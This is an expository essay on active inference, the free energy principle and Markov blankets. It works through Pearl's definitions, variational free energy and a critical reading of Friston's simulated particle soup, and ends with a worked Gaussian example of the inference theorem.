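# Active inference and Markov blankets as descriptions of agents, natural and artificial

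## Definitions of Markov blankets and free energy

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act, and also a method for building artificial agents. Both are based on a single quantity, variational free energy, which measures how badly an agent's beliefs and its model of the world fit what it senses. An agent perceives by revising its beliefs to lower the free energy, and acts by changing the world so that its next sensations fit the model better. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the idea in the 2000s as an account of the brain. Since then he and others have extended it to cells, organisms and societies, and engineers have begun to design robots and software with it.

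A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Once one knows the values of the variables in the blanket, the variables inside and outside it carry no information about each other. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s, in work on reasoning from uncertain evidence. Friston borrowed it to define an agent as anything separated from its surroundings by a Markov blanket made up of its senses and actions.

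Markov blankets and free energy can together be used to describe a very wide range of systems. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues list uses ranging from the boundaries of the mind to the Earth's climate. If the description fits everything, it may only restate the variables, model and preferences supplied by the person describing the system. The only way to find out is to apply it to particular systems, which requires exact definitions.

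### Conditional independence

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable when this holds for someone who already knows the third. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, define it for sets of variables X, Y and Z by the equation

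$$P(x, y \mid z) = P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z),$$

which must hold for every combination of values for which $P(z) > 0$. An equivalent form is easier to read: $P(x \mid y, z) = P(x \mid z)$ whenever both sides make sense. To someone who has z, y is no further help in guessing x.

Pearl's own illustration has become a standard one, and Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning* repeats it. A house has an alarm. A burglary sets it off, and so does an earthquake. A neighbour who hears the alarm phones the owner. One can draw this as a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences and no way of following the arrows round in a circle. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents, and the ones its own arrows lead to are its children. Each variable comes with a table of its probabilities given its parents,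 and the product of the tables is the joint probability of everything:

$$P(B, E, A, C) = P(B)\,P(E)\,P(A \mid B, E)\,P(C \mid A),$$

with B for burglary, E for earthquake, A for alarm and C for the call.

In an example from Stanford CS221's *Bayesian networks* teaching notes, burglary and earthquake are independent, each with a probability of 0.05, and an alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. We can add a neighbour who phones 90% of the time when the alarm is sounding and 5% of the time when it is silent. A call raises the owner's probability of a burglary from 5% to about 34%, so the call and the burglary are not independent. If the owner can already see on a screen that the alarm is on, the probability of a burglary is 1/(2 − 0.05), about 51%, whether or not the neighbour phones, so burglary and call are conditionally independent given the alarm.

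### Colliders

Before any news arrives, burglary and earthquake are independent, so hearing of an earthquake leaves the probability of a burglary at 5%. They become dependent once the owner knows that the alarm is on. That knowledge raises the probability of a burglary to 51%, and a report of an earthquake then lowers it back to 5%, because the earthquake already accounts for the alarm. Statisticians call this explaining away, and they call a variable where two arrows meet head to head, as they do at the alarm, a collider. The earthquake changes what a person who knows about the alarm can infer about a burglary, without affecting whether one occurs.

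Pearl worked out the general rule before the term "Markov blanket" existed. A path through a middle variable can take three forms, as Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, sets out:

- In a chain (burglary → alarm → call), the ends are dependent, and knowing the middle variable makes them independent.
- In a fork, where one cause has two effects, the same is true.
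- In a collider, the ends are independent, and knowing the middle variable can make them dependent.

Knowing a later consequence of a collider has the same effect as knowing the collider. In the example, an owner who has heard only the phone call and cannot see the alarm puts the probability of a burglary at 34%, and learning of an earthquake still lowers it to 5%. A path through a collider is therefore blocked if the collider and all its consequences are unknown. A set of known variables separates two others if it blocks every path between them, a criterion Pearl later named d-separation.

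So learning the value of one variable can create a dependence between others as well as remove one. This makes it risky to judge by eye which variables shield a system from its surroundings, because a variable that seems to shield the system may be a collider.

### Blanket and boundary

Pearl (1988) defined Markov blankets and Markov boundaries in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, restate the definitions to cover a group of target variables as well as a single one. For a target T among a model's variables V, a set M of the other variables is a Markov blanket of T if, given M, T is independent of all the remaining variables. A Markov boundary of T is a Markov blanket of T with no proper subset that is also a blanket of T. Many writers, including Bruineberg and colleagues, say "Markov blanket"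 when they mean the boundary.

In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents (co-parents) form a Markov blanket around it. In the example, burglary has no parents. Its only child is the alarm, whose other parent is the earthquake, so the blanket of burglary is alarm and earthquake. A burglary is certain if the alarm is on and there is no earthquake, has a probability of 5% if the alarm is on and there is an earthquake, and has a probability of zero if the alarm is silent. Knowing about the phone call changes none of these probabilities. The call would also be irrelevant if we knew only the state of the alarm, but knowing about the earthquake could still change the probability of a burglary, so the blanket has to include co-parents.

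The earthquake belongs to the blanket because, for someone who knows whether the alarm went off, it is evidence about whether there was a burglary. It neither causes burglaries nor results from them, and it need not be anywhere near the burglar. Pearl's definition does not require a blanket to be a surface or to lie between two things in space.

Every variable in a model also has a blanket, since all the other variables together always form one. Any set that contains a blanket of a variable, but not the variable itself, is a blanket too. The idea is therefore informative only when the blanket is minimal, and minimality is harder to read off a diagram. Pearl and colleagues warn that the blankets their rule produces are not always minimal, because the diagram depends on the order in which the modeller adds the variables. Russell and Norvig give a bad case, using a version of the example with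 two neighbours. If the modeller adds the two phone calls first, then earthquake, burglary and alarm, every variable ends up connected to every other. The network needs 31 separate probabilities, as many as a full table of all the combinations. It can represent exactly the same joint distribution as the sensible network, but the rule now gives all four other variables as the blanket of burglary.

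A variable can also have more than one boundary. Liu and Liu attribute every such case to information equivalence, where two different sets of variables carry the same information about the target. In the alarm example, the alarm sounds exactly when there is a burglary or an earthquake, so knowing about both of those is enough to know the state of the alarm. The phone call therefore has two boundaries, the alarm alone and the pair of burglary and earthquake. If the alarm were slightly unreliable, so that every combination of values had some probability above zero, only the alarm would be a boundary. The parents, children and co-parents are the only boundary if the network is faithful to the distribution, meaning that it displays all the independences in the distribution and no others.

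Agents have many internal variables, so the relevant Markov blanket is that of a group of variables. Liu and Liu prove that one can usually find a group's blanket by merging the blankets of its individual variables and removing the group's own variables from the result. The exceptions again come from information equivalence.

### Generative models and surprisal

The theory's account of belief comes from Bayesian statistics, not from the definition of a Markov blanket, and a game with two bags of marbles is enough to explain it. In one bag 80% of the marbles are red, and in the other 20% are. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag, draws a marble out of the player's sight, and holds up the marble, which is red. The player has to infer which bag it came from.

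A generative model is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes x and observations y, usually written as a prior times a likelihood, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Here the hidden cause is the bag, the prior gives each bag 0.5, and the likelihood of red is 0.8 for the mostly red bag and 0.2 for the other. Summing over the bags gives the overall probability of the observation, $p(\text{red}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the correct belief about the bags after seeing the red marble, which is 0.8 for the mostly red bag and 0.2 for the other.

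The surprisal of an observation $y$ is $-\ln p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to it, so less likely observations have higher surprisal. The red marble has probability 0.5, so its surprisal is $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.693$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Surprisal depends on both the observation and the model. If the modeller had assumed that the person picks the mostly red bag nine times out of ten, the probability of red would be 0.74 and the surprisal of the same marble would be 0.301. Anyone who says that a system keeps its surprisal low should therefore say whose model supplies the probabilities.

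### Variational free energy

The sum over causes has only two terms in a game with two bags, but in realistic models it can have too many to compute. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 unknowns, small by current standards, each with ten possible values. Computing the probability of an observation would require adding up $10^{80}$ terms. Variational inference avoids the sum by turning inference into a search. One picks a family of candidate beliefs q(x) that are easy to handle, scores each one, and keeps the best.

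The score needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions q and p are the same. Swapping q and p generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, the divergence of the even belief (0.5, 0.5) from the posterior (0.8, 0.2) is 0.223 nats, while the divergence of the posterior from the belief is 0.193 nats.

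One would like to pick the q with the smallest divergence from the true posterior, but the posterior is exactly what one cannot compute. Variational free energy gets round this, because it needs only the joint probabilities, which the modeller wrote down at the start:

$$F[q] = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x, y)}.$$

Factorising the joint distribution in two different ways gives the two standard decompositions. Writing $p(x, y) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$ gives divergence plus surprisal:

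$$F[q] = D_{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\big) - \ln p(y).$$

Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never below surprisal, and it equals surprisal when q is the exact posterior. The surprisal term does not contain q at all. Lowering F by changing the belief therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and one approaches the posterior without having computed it. Writing $p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$ instead gives complexity minus accuracy:

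$$F[q] = D_{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) - \sum_x q(x) \ln p(y \mid x).$$

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the belief explains the observation, measured as an average log-likelihood. The best belief moves away from the prior only until moving further would add more complexity than accuracy.

Here are three possible beliefs about the bags after a red marble, with all values in nats:

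| Belief (mostly red bag, other bag) | Divergence from posterior | Surprisal | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

A belief that stays at (0.5, 0.5) after the draw has zero complexity but explains the red marble badly. Jumping to certainty explains it as well as any belief could, but adds complexity. In this game, both mistakes give exactly the same free energy. The exact posterior lies between them, and its free energy equals the surprisal.

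The name is an analogy with statistical physics, where free energy is an energy minus an entropy term. F has the same form if $-\ln p(x, y)$ is treated as an energy. The resemblance is mathematical, and one cannot infer from a low F alone how much fuel or heat a system uses. Machine learning researchers call $-F$ the evidence lower bound.

The surprisal column in the table never changes because revising beliefs cannot make an observation that has already happened more probable under the model. An agent that can move, however, can obtain a different observation. Suppose a modeller describes a lizard with a generative model that gives high probability to a warm skin. On a cold morning the lizard's sensations have high surprisal, and basking in the sun lowers it. Active inference represents preferences this way, as observations to which the model assigns high probability. In an artificial agent,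 the designer specifies them. When the agent plans, it does not yet have the observations that would follow, so it scores each plan by an expected free energy, which combines how far the likely outcomes fall short of its preferences with how much it would learn.

### The free energy principle and active inference

The free energy principle is a claim about nature, while active inference is a way of modelling or building agents, though people often use the two names interchangeably. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) states the principle as the claim that any self-organising system that is statistically separate from its environment, and that maintains itself at a steady state, can be construed as minimising variational free energy, and so as inferring the hidden state of its environment. The system need not have a brain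 or have been designed for this purpose.

De Vries starts the argument from three assumptions. First, the system and its environment change over time under fixed forces plus random noise. Second, the probability distribution over their joint states no longer changes, although the states themselves keep moving. Third, the variables can be divided into external, internal, sensory and active states, with the sensory and active states forming a Markov blanket. The assumptions about noise and steady state imply that the average motion has two parts, one that pushes towards more probable states and one that circulates among equally probable ones. Given the blanket, one can write the motion of the internal and active states without mentioning the external states. The internal and active states tend on average to move towards lower surprisal, calculated from the steady-state probabilities.

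So far the argument concerns only motion. To get to inference, one must also treat each internal state as standing for a belief about the outside, for instance by reading off a best guess and a margin of uncertainty. De Vries acknowledges that this step is "not forced by the dynamics themselves" and that more than one such reading is possible. The principle can therefore be challenged in several ways. Real systems may lack the blanket or the steady state that the derivation needs. The derivation may contain gaps, and Millidge and colleagues devote an appendix to disputes about that. Even if the assumptions and derivation hold, the talk of belief may still be an optional interpretation of a drift towards probable states.

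Active inference can be used as a method without assuming steady states or boundaries. A modeller writes down a generative model, chooses a family of candidate beliefs and a way of searching through it, and has a computer minimise free energy. The result may be a hypothesis about how a rat explores, which experiments can refute, or a robot controller, which may work well or badly. The mathematics of the two bags is enough to justify the method. De Vries, following a 2022 textbook by Parr and colleagues, distinguishes a "high road" to active inference, which starts from physics, from a "low road", which starts from probability theory. An engineer can take the low road even if the argument from physics turns out to fail.

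A program that plays a game well by minimising free energy is no evidence for the free energy principle, because the programmer designed it to minimise free energy. Nor, if the principle is true, is that a reason to prefer active inference to a rival method, because a robot using the rival method would fit the principle's description as well, provided it kept a Markov blanket and a steady state. Evidence about performance has to come from tests of particular programs. De Vries recommends active inference to engineers for its design, mainly because perception, learning and control can share one objective, but offers no benchmark comparisons.

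### From the brain to living things

The free energy principle began as a theory of the brain, and Millidge and colleagues divide its history into two phases. In the 2000s, most prominently in a 2006 paper with Kilner and Harrison, Friston argued informally that a living thing has to resist disorder, which means keeping to a narrow range of states, and that a brain could do this by minimising free energy as a computable stand-in for its long-run average surprisal. This built on an older idea from cybernetics, Conant and Ashby's (1970) claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The second phase began in 2012 and 2013, when Friston recast the argument in the physics of noisy systems and used the Markov blanket to separate organism from environment, which extended the claim from brains to anything that holds itself together. Bruineberg and colleagues show that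 Friston's earlier papers used "Markov blanket" as Pearl had, for a property of the variables in a statistical model that determines which of them a calculation can ignore. From 2012 on, Friston also used the term for a boundary in the world, and they object that the acceptance of Pearl's concept does not automatically justify the new one. They single out "Life as we know it" (2013) for this change, a paper in which Friston simulated a primordial soup of particles and looked for a Markov blanket in what formed.

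## A simulated soup of particles

Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, argued that lifelike organisation is almost inevitable in any collection of things that influence one another only at short range. He conceded that his earlier argument about resisting disorder was somewhat tautological and reversed it, claiming that anything that lasts will appear to minimise free energy, and therefore to infer what is going on outside it. He supported this with a mathematical argument, which he called heuristic, and a simulation of a primordial soup.

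### The particles

The soup consists of 128 particles that move in a plane. Besides a position and a velocity, each particle has three numbers that stand for its electrochemical state. Left alone, these numbers would follow the Lorenz equations, a well-known system whose solutions wander chaotically within a limited range and never repeat. Most particles go through this motion quickly and a few slowly. The particles interact as follows:

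- The electrochemical state of a particle responds to the average state of the particles within a distance of 1.
- Particles repel each other strongly at close quarters, and a weaker force attracts particles whose third electrochemical numbers agree.
- Friction slows every particle down, and a pull towards the centre keeps the soup together.

Friston also stopped a random third of the particles from influencing the electrochemical states of the others. These "closed" particles still responded to their neighbours and exerted forces on them.

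The computer adds random noise and advances the soup in steps of 1/512 of a second for 2,048 simulated seconds, or about a million steps. Depending on the settings, the particles can behave like a thin gas, settle into something like a crystal, or keep colliding violently and flying apart without ever calming down. For most settings, they fly apart at first, fall back towards the centre, and after about 1,000 seconds jostle gently with their neighbours. Friston treats this gentle jostling as a steady state.

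### Internal, external, sensory and active states

Friston divides the states of any system with a Markov blanket into four groups. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states. Internal states influence active states, which influence external states. Internal states cannot directly affect sensory states, and external states cannot directly affect active states. In his comparison with a living cell, the membrane corresponds to the sensory states, the protein filaments beneath it to the active states, and the rest of the interior to the internal states.

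To find these groups in the soup, he made a matrix A with a row and a column for each particle. An entry is 1 if the column's particle influenced the row's particle at least once in the last 256 seconds, and 0 if it never did. Let χ be a list of 128 ones and zeros that marks some chosen group of particles. The blanket of the group then consists of all the particles outside it for which the product Bχ is above zero, where

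$$B = A + A^{T} + A^{T}A.$$

The three terms pick out the group's children, its parents and its children's parents. In the alarm example, with only the burglary marked, the first term gives the alarm, the second gives nothing, and the third gives the earthquake (and the burglary itself, which is then dropped).

To choose a starting group for this rule, Friston computed the principal eigenvector of B, which scores each particle by how densely it connects to other well-connected particles. He labelled the eight highest-scoring particles internal, which left 38 in the blanket and 82 external. He called a blanket particle sensory if any external particle influenced it, and active otherwise.

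The eight internal particles lay close together in a small loop, with active particles around them and sensory particles further out. Friston compares this to a cell whose skeleton supports the receptors on its surface. The closed particles had all moved to the edge of the soup, and no run of the simulation produced a closed internal particle.

The layers follow from the rule for drawing the blanket, so they are not a discovery. Internal particles are never closed, so any blanket particle within range of one is its child. The rule puts every non-internal parent of such a child in the blanket, so no external particle can influence the child, which makes it active. Sensory particles must therefore lie beyond the range of the internal ones. This means that no sensory particle in the soup influences an internal one directly, although sensory states do so in Friston's general scheme.

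Bruineberg and colleagues add that the choice of eight seems arbitrary, that a different threshold for coupling would have given a very different matrix, and that an enclosing shell is to be expected when particles are dense and interact at short range. They also object that the matrix leaves out the physical forces. Friston writes that one matrix covers both kinds of influence, but this cannot be true of the closed particles, which push their neighbours but have no outgoing entries. A closed particle can count as external even while it pushes an active one.

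### The evidence for inference

If internal states represent external ones, one should be able to predict external events from internal activity. Friston summarised the electrochemical activity of the eight internal particles over the last 512 seconds as 32 patterns. For each of the 82 external particles, he then looked for the combination of patterns that best matched its movement. The best match was for the particle furthest from the centre of the group, which made a sudden excursion at about 300 seconds. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link between internal and external states but preserves the rhythms of each. Five external particles scored higher in the original analysis than any did in the reversed one.

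Friston puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. His calculation treats the best reversed score as an exact threshold that one chance score in 82 would pass, but that threshold is itself a random result. If internal activity had nothing to do with external movement, each of the five highest of all 164 scores would be about equally likely to come from either analysis, and all five would come from the true analysis about 3% of the time. Even the 3% is correct only if the scores are independent, which is doubtful for particles that push one another around. The result suggests a link, but much less strongly than the published figure does.

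Friston also remarks that the internal activity seemed to change before the excursion. However, his patterns mix internal activity from up to 16 seconds before and after each moment, so activity that followed the excursion could appear to precede it. "Prediction" here means correlation, which one would expect among coupled oscillators. Friston himself cites Christiaan Huygens, who found in the seventeenth century that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. Few people would say that one clock infers the position of the other's pendulum. Friston also grants that the test doesn't show whether internal states register external events or help to cause them. He did not compare the internal states with the correct Bayesian belief about the external particles.

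He then borrowed a method from neuropsychology, which studies what a part of the brain does by observing people with damage to it. He "lesioned" the active, sensory or internal particles by making them closed, and followed the soup for another 512 seconds. An intact group kept its arrangement. Lesioned active particles left the interior, and sensory particles moved into it. Lesioned sensory particles drifted away, while lesioned internal particles quickly moved out through their own blanket.

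Friston takes this as evidence that the system actively maintains itself. A simpler explanation is that the attraction between particles depends on agreement between their electrochemical states, so particles that can no longer influence their neighbours will probably stop agreeing with them and lose the attraction that held them in place. This would also explain the closed particles at the edge. Friston does not report lesioning a similar number of external particles, a test that would have shown whether groups without this kind of blanket fall apart as easily.

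### From short-range forces to apparent inference

The mathematical argument is more general than the simulation. If things influence each other directly only when they are close, distant things can affect each other only through whatever lies between them. Friston concludes that the things in between form a Markov blanket. His main example is a cell membrane. A candle flame has no blanket on his account, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. His conclusion assumes that things with no direct influence on each other are conditionally independent, which the next section tests on three variables.

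The second step concerns the steady state. Let x be the state of everything in the system, p(x) its steady-state probability and f(x) its average motion. In the simplest case, where Γ and R are constant matrices,

$$f(x) = (\Gamma + R)\,\nabla \ln p(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla \ln p(x)$ points in the direction of steepest increase in log-probability. The matrix Γ, which depends on the strength of the noise, gives the push towards more probable states, and R gives the circulation. Friston compares the result to walking up a winding mountain path.

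A marble rolling in a shaken bowl is a simple example. It spends most of its time near the bottom, so p is highest there, and on average the marble moves towards higher p. But p is high at the bottom only because the slope of the bowl sends the marble there. The motion and the noise determine the steady-state probabilities, so saying that the state moves towards higher probability describes the same motion again.

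The third step divides x into external states ψ, sensory states s, active states a and internal states λ. External states have no direct influence on the motion of a and λ, but the equation has them climbing a slope that seems to depend on ψ. Friston resolves this by averaging over the external states, so that a and λ climb $\ln p(s, a, \lambda)$, the log-probability of the system's own states.

To get from climbing to inference, he lets each internal state stand for a belief $q(\psi \mid \lambda)$ about the external states. The free energy is again surprisal plus a divergence:

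$$F(s,a,\lambda) = -\ln p(s,a,\lambda) + D_{KL}\big(q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid s,a,\lambda)\big).$$

If the belief is the exact posterior, climbing the log-probability is the same as descending the free energy. This condition is hard to meet because, given a Markov blanket, the posterior depends only on s and a, while the belief depends only on λ. In a noisy system, the same internal state can occur with different blanket states, and one belief cannot match several different posteriors. Later versions of the theory therefore use the average internal state for each blanket state.

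The last step in the argument is that a system of this kind will appear to preserve itself. At steady state, the long-run average of surprisal is the entropy, a measure of how widely the states spread, so anything that keeps free energy low also limits the spread. Friston calls this apparent self-regulation "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests".

The simulation bears on these steps very unevenly:

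| Step in the argument | What Friston did in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Influence is short-range | Built it into the equations |
| A blanket separates inside from outside | Derived a blanket from the couplings, without testing for conditional independence |
| The system reaches a steady state | Judged this from the way the motion settled down |
| Internal and active states climb the log-probability | Assumed it from the mathematics |
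| Internal states stand for beliefs about external states | Found a correlation between internal activity and external movement |
| The system preserves itself | Showed that the group breaks up after lesions |

### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues are concerned mainly with what people have concluded from the soup, rather than with its details. They distinguish between a real primordial soup, the simulated particles that represent it, and the matrix that summarises the simulation. Friston found his blanket in the matrix, then coloured the particles to match and wrote of systems that "possess" a Markov blanket. The critics call this a reification fallacy, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a concrete thing.

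Bruineberg and colleagues introduce two names to keep the two uses apart. A Pearl blanket is a Markov blanket as Pearl defined it, a feature of a statistical model, while a Friston blanket is a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They compare the two to contour lines and rivers on a map. Both are useful to a walker, but only the rivers are there on the ground. They accuse writers on the free energy principle of treating features of a model as real boundaries.

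Both attitudes are easy to find in papers from the same period. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?*, a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, defines a Markov blanket as a set of states that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system", so the modeller decides where the boundary lies. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, a 2020 simulation paper by Palacios and colleagues, including Friston, concludes that blankets are necessary for life and speculates that they may be "synonymous with existence". In a draft of their article, Bruineberg and colleagues found both attitudes in a 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues. It describes blankets as a result of a system's dynamics, so that organisms "carve out their own boundaries", and later refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens".

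The critics use the knee-jerk reflex to show what can go wrong. Either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire, which moves the leg. If the brain's command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its child, and the hammer, which is a co-parent. Because the doctor's intention influences the hammer, the hammer becomes one of the patient's sensory states. Treating the spinal neurons as internal does not help, because someone else could also move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then become one of the patient's active states. Like the earthquake in the alarm example, the hammer is relevant to inference because it helps explain a shared effect, but that does not make it part of the patient.

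One could object that the network is too crude, since the hammer strikes a tendon and not a neuron. A finer network would replace the hammer in the blanket with something else. Bruineberg and colleagues see this as a further problem, because the blanket's location then depends on how much detail the modeller includes. There is always some cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse.

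Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three ways of reading claims about blankets. A literalist believes that the world itself is a network made up of smaller networks. A realist believes that the network only represents the world, but that its blankets correspond to real boundaries. An instrumentalist claims only that it is useful to model a system as if it had a blanket. They find the instrumentalist reading unobjectionable, but think it cannot settle where an organism or a mind ends. The literalist, they say, assumes a picture of reality that the mathematics was supposed to establish. The realist has to explain why one network is the right one, and anyone who can explain that already knows most of what is needed to find the boundary.

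This criticism seems fair when applied to the soup. Friston had decided how many particles were internal and which influences counted before he used the matrix to find a blanket. The simulation is still interesting as a toy model, and Bruineberg and colleagues compare it to work on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Researchers have used the Game of Life to make ideas about self-maintenance precise, but they do not claim to have found the boundaries of real organisms.

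### Replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries on the article. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a modelling tool, but they see a continuum between the two readings where the critics see a sharp division. The soup gives their view some support because Friston's blanket is partly found and partly chosen. The couplings in his matrix are facts about the simulated particles, but he chose the number eight himself.

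In *Making Reification Concrete*, Andrews (2022) objects that the critics never define reification. The paper supplies a definition and argues that the uses the critics object to fall short of full-blown reification.

Another reply compares blankets with averages. A mean is a mathematical quantity, but it is no fallacy to say that a group of people has a mean height, which is a fact about them once the group and the measurement are specified. Similarly, a physical system has a Markov blanket if its variables satisfy the equation for conditional independence. This is a good answer to the complaint that a blanket is too abstract to belong to anything real, and it means that measurements could settle whether a particular blanket exists. It gives much less support to the claim that blankets are the boundaries of agents. People whose surnames begin with K also have a mean height, but that does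 not make them a family. Every variable in a model has a blanket, so something further has to explain why only a few blankets mark the edge of an organism.

The critics divide the field into two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a scientist or an animal uses a model to work out something hidden. In "inference within a model", as in the soup, one part of a modelled system appears to infer the state of another part. Some commentators reject this division, replying that both programmes try to describe real features of organisms, cognitive models in the first case and sensorimotor boundaries in the second. The programmes may well share that aim, but the first has a better way of checking its results. Neuroscientists can compare several models of how a person directs their gaze and see which best predicts recordings of the person's brain activity and eye movements. Friston's simulation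 includes no comparable test of different ways to draw the boundary.

Friston's own commentary, *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), addresses three questions: whether Pearl and Friston blankets are distinct, whether anyone uses blankets to make claims about what exists, and whether a system has one privileged blanket. He had already raised the third question in 2013. An animal's blanket encloses those of its organs, which enclose those of their cells, and he thought the universe probably contained uncountably many blankets. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose states vary least. But he noted that a petrified stone has low entropy too, and suggested that living things also move among their states while returning to a limited number of them.

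In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) organised their response to the commentaries around whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using Friston blankets commits a person to believing about the world, and what they can explain. The commentaries did not persuade them, and they ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

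## Three coupled variables with noise

Friston's argument about the soup assumes that when two things have no direct influence on each other, whatever lies between them forms a Markov blanket. We can't check this exactly in the soup, because its equations give no formula for the steady-state probabilities. With three variables and linear equations, we can work out the probabilities by hand. Systems this small are also enough to examine the central theorem of the free energy principle, that internal states behind a blanket encode beliefs about external states.

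### Linear equations and the precision matrix

Let ψ be an external variable, b a blanket variable and λ an internal variable, each measured as a departure from its long-run average. Write x for the three together. A linear stochastic equation gives their change over a short time dt as

$$dx = -Kx\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,dW.$$

The matrix K contains the couplings. For instance, the entry in row λ and column b sets how strongly b acts on λ. The term dW adds independent random kicks of equal strength to the three variables, so the noise has covariance 2I, where I is the identity matrix.

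If the couplings pull the variables back towards zero, the system settles into a steady state with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its covariance matrix Σ satisfies

$$K\Sigma + \Sigma K^{T} = 2I.$$

The left side is the rate at which the couplings reduce the variables' spread, and the right side is the rate at which the noise increases it.

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Pi = \Sigma^{-1}$, and the steady-state probability of x is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac{1}{2}x^{T}\Pi x)$. The entry $\Pi_{\psi\lambda}$ multiplies the product ψλ in the exponent. If that entry is zero, the exponent splits into one part that contains only ψ and b and another that contains only b and λ. The probability then factorises, and ψ and λ are independent given b. If the entry is not zero, they are dependent. In a Gaussian system, therefore, b is a Markov blanket exactly when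 $\Pi_{\psi\lambda} = 0$. An equivalent test is whether the conditional covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\psi,\lambda \mid b) = \Sigma_{\psi\lambda} - \frac{\Sigma_{\psi b}\,\Sigma_{b\lambda}}{\Sigma_{bb}}$$

is zero.

### Reciprocal coupling

Picture three metal blocks in a row. The middle block exchanges heat with both of its neighbours, and the two end blocks also exchange heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature. With all the rates set to 1, the coupling matrix is

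$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros in the corners mean that the end blocks never touch. Because K is symmetric, the steady-state equation has the simple solution $\Sigma = K^{-1}$:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 4 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The temperatures of the end blocks each have a variance of 3/4, and their covariance is 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. Given the temperature of the middle block, their covariance is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 0$, so the middle block is a Markov blanket, as Friston's argument implies.

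### From a blanket to a belief

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, derive the inference theorem for Gaussian steady states. They begin with two averages. Among all the moments at which the blanket has the value b, the external and internal variables have the averages

$$\bar\psi(b) = \frac{\Sigma_{\psi b}}{\Sigma_{bb}}\,b, \qquad \bar\lambda(b) = \frac{\Sigma_{\lambda b}}{\Sigma_{bb}}\,b.$$

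For the metal blocks, both averages are b/2. The synchronisation map σ takes the average internal state to the average external state, so $\sigma(\bar\lambda(b)) = \bar\psi(b)$ for every b. For the blocks, σ(λ) = λ.

A synchronisation map does not always exist. If two blanket states lead to the same average internal state but different average external states, no function can recover the external average from the internal one. The internal states then have too little capacity to represent the external states. Da Costa and colleagues show that the map exists with probability 1 if there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables and the precision entries linking them are drawn at random.

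The next step is to assign to each internal state λ a belief about ψ. The belief is a Gaussian with mean σ(λ) and with the same variance that ψ really has once b is known, which is 1/2 for the blocks. The free energy is

$$F(b,\lambda) = -\ln p(b,\lambda) + D_{KL}\big(q(\psi \mid \lambda)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid b)\big).$$

For a fixed b, the first term is lowest at the most probable internal state, which in a Gaussian system is also the average one. The divergence is zero at that state, because the belief assigned to it has the same mean and variance as the true posterior. The average internal state therefore minimises free energy, and the belief assigned to it is exactly the Bayesian posterior.

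Da Costa and colleagues extend this result to action by splitting the blanket into sensory and active states. The average active state, given the sensory state, also minimises free energy. In a Gaussian system, this means keeping a weighted sum of squared deviations from a set point low, a standard problem in control engineering. The set point is the mean of the steady state, so the system's "goal" is the condition it already fluctuates around. In their simulations, average free energy fell after a surprising disturbance, though not always steadily.

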